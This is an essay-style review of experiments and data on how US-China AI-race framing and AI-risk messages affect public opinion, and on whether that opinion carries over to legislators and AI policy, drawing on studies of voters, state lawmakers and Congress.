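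If strength of support follows a bell curve, the overall rise is about half a standard deviation, or about four times the effect of the 400-word article on AI's risks in the May 2024 experiment. Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, even after allowing for the fact that Democrats had less room to rise. Without a control group, Hatz and colleagues can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of everything else that happened that year, and officials are not typical voters. But a year of news can plausibly shift opinion more than one article can, because it reaches people repeatedly and also changes what their friends and party leaders say.

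Events can change people's opinions, which makes old experiments hard to apply. The size of an effect measured before an event may no longer be accurate afterward.

### Audiences in other countries

A message about an AI race reaches people in both the US and China, and an agreement needs support from both governments. *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* is a rare test of how reminders of technological rivalry affect people in China. The reminders increased willingness to share personal data, and this effect was more likely among men and people with a college education. They also strengthened the belief that data help Chinese companies compete in AI.

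This last result suggests that participants saw sharing their data as a patriotic way to help win the race. Americans might respond similarly to a request with an equally obvious connection to the rivalry, such as accepting a data center nearby, but the link between the race and a safety test is less direct. The experiment also can't show that American men or graduates would be the most responsive, because nationalism probably explains the differences between groups and may be distributed differently in the United States.

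The seminar abstract *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* describes two further experiments on AI and national feeling. In one, signals of a technological threat made people feel less positive toward a foreign AI system. In the other, the researchers described an AI model with the same performance to everyone but attributed it to the respondents' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. The abstract reports that national origin affects judgments of AI but gives no effect sizes.

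Keeping performance constant improves on studies that compare real products, where people may dislike a foreign system simply because it is worse. The open-source label is also useful, because if people rated the shared model as highly as their own country's, hostility to the rival would explain the penalty for foreign AI better than pride in domestic AI would. A cooperative message could then appeal to people's acceptance of shared models. But people can distrust a rival's chatbot and still want their government to reach an agreement with that rival, so these ratings are only indirect evidence of either framing's effect on policy.

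### From opinion to law

Results from surveys of the public may not hold for the people who vote on AI bills in Congress or negotiate with China. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment on lawmakers. In late 2021, the researchers and a nonpartisan think tank emailed about 7,300 state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions of the email, which contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and emphasized either competition or ethics. The competition story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

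Legislators were equally likely to engage with the competition and ethics emails, regardless of party. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* found that stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%, compared with the background email. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 legislators had engaged with the background email, about 13 would have engaged with a story.

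Schiff and Schiff counted clicks on links and sign-ups for the webinar, which show interest rather than agreement. A legislator who distrusts the race argument might open a fact sheet about China to prepare a reply. Another limitation is that the alternative message was about harms at home, not cooperation between countries. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that lawmakers pay attention to AI only when China is mentioned.

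Experiments can test how an argument affects what officials do, as well as what they tell a survey. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes working for a caucus in a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, met about 75 legislators and briefed each of them on four bills picked at random. The briefings made legislators more likely to cosponsor the bills, a public commitment that is closer to a vote than a survey answer is. None of this concerned AI.

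Persuading the public would not necessarily persuade officials. In the Twitter data, Schiff found that members of Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did. A rise of one standard deviation in public posts was associated with a 22% rise in congressional posts. For posts about international competition, the corresponding rise was 4% and could easily be due to chance. Schiff suggests that on geopolitical questions, politicians may look to experts instead.

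That is possible, but Congress averaged less than one post a week about competition. A rough calculation from the published p-value gives a 95% confidence interval from about −18% to +25%, so the public could have had as much influence on this subject as on AI in general. Both groups may also have been reacting to the same news, and a politician can post more often about a subject without changing position on it.

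State legislators take their priorities from constituents and national politicians, and respond most to politically engaged partisans in their own state, according to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025). A survey experiment averages over all respondents, so the average effect of a race message would overstate its political importance if it moved only people who never contact a legislator, and understate it if it moved mainly activists.

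Opinion data can help predict which positions are risky for a politician. Voting against safety tests is riskier when 80% of voters want them than when 40% do. The data can't predict whether a bill will reach a vote, how hard companies will lobby or whether a governor will sign it. A treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, so a five-point shift in national opinion might change no votes or might decide the outcome. Large majorities in 2026 wanted government safety rules, but the accord Trump signed with six AI firms was voluntary.

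People can also agree about a danger but disagree about what to do. Of the 129 state legislators surveyed for *How New Issues Become Polarized*, 73% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties. But 67% of the Democrats preferred formal regulation to softer kinds of oversight, compared with 38% of the Republicans. Only about 2% of those invited took part, so the exact figures are uncertain. Votes in Illinois followed a similar pattern, though. A 2019 bill that made employers tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews passed with support from both parties. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.

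Survey experiments on framing vary the argument for a policy while keeping the policy the same, but in real debate both can change together. Supporters of a 2019 Idaho bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. When opponents called the bias speculative, the sponsor began to stress transparency instead and dropped that requirement. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously. An experiment that varied only the argument would not have measured the effect of dropping the requirement, which helped win those votes.
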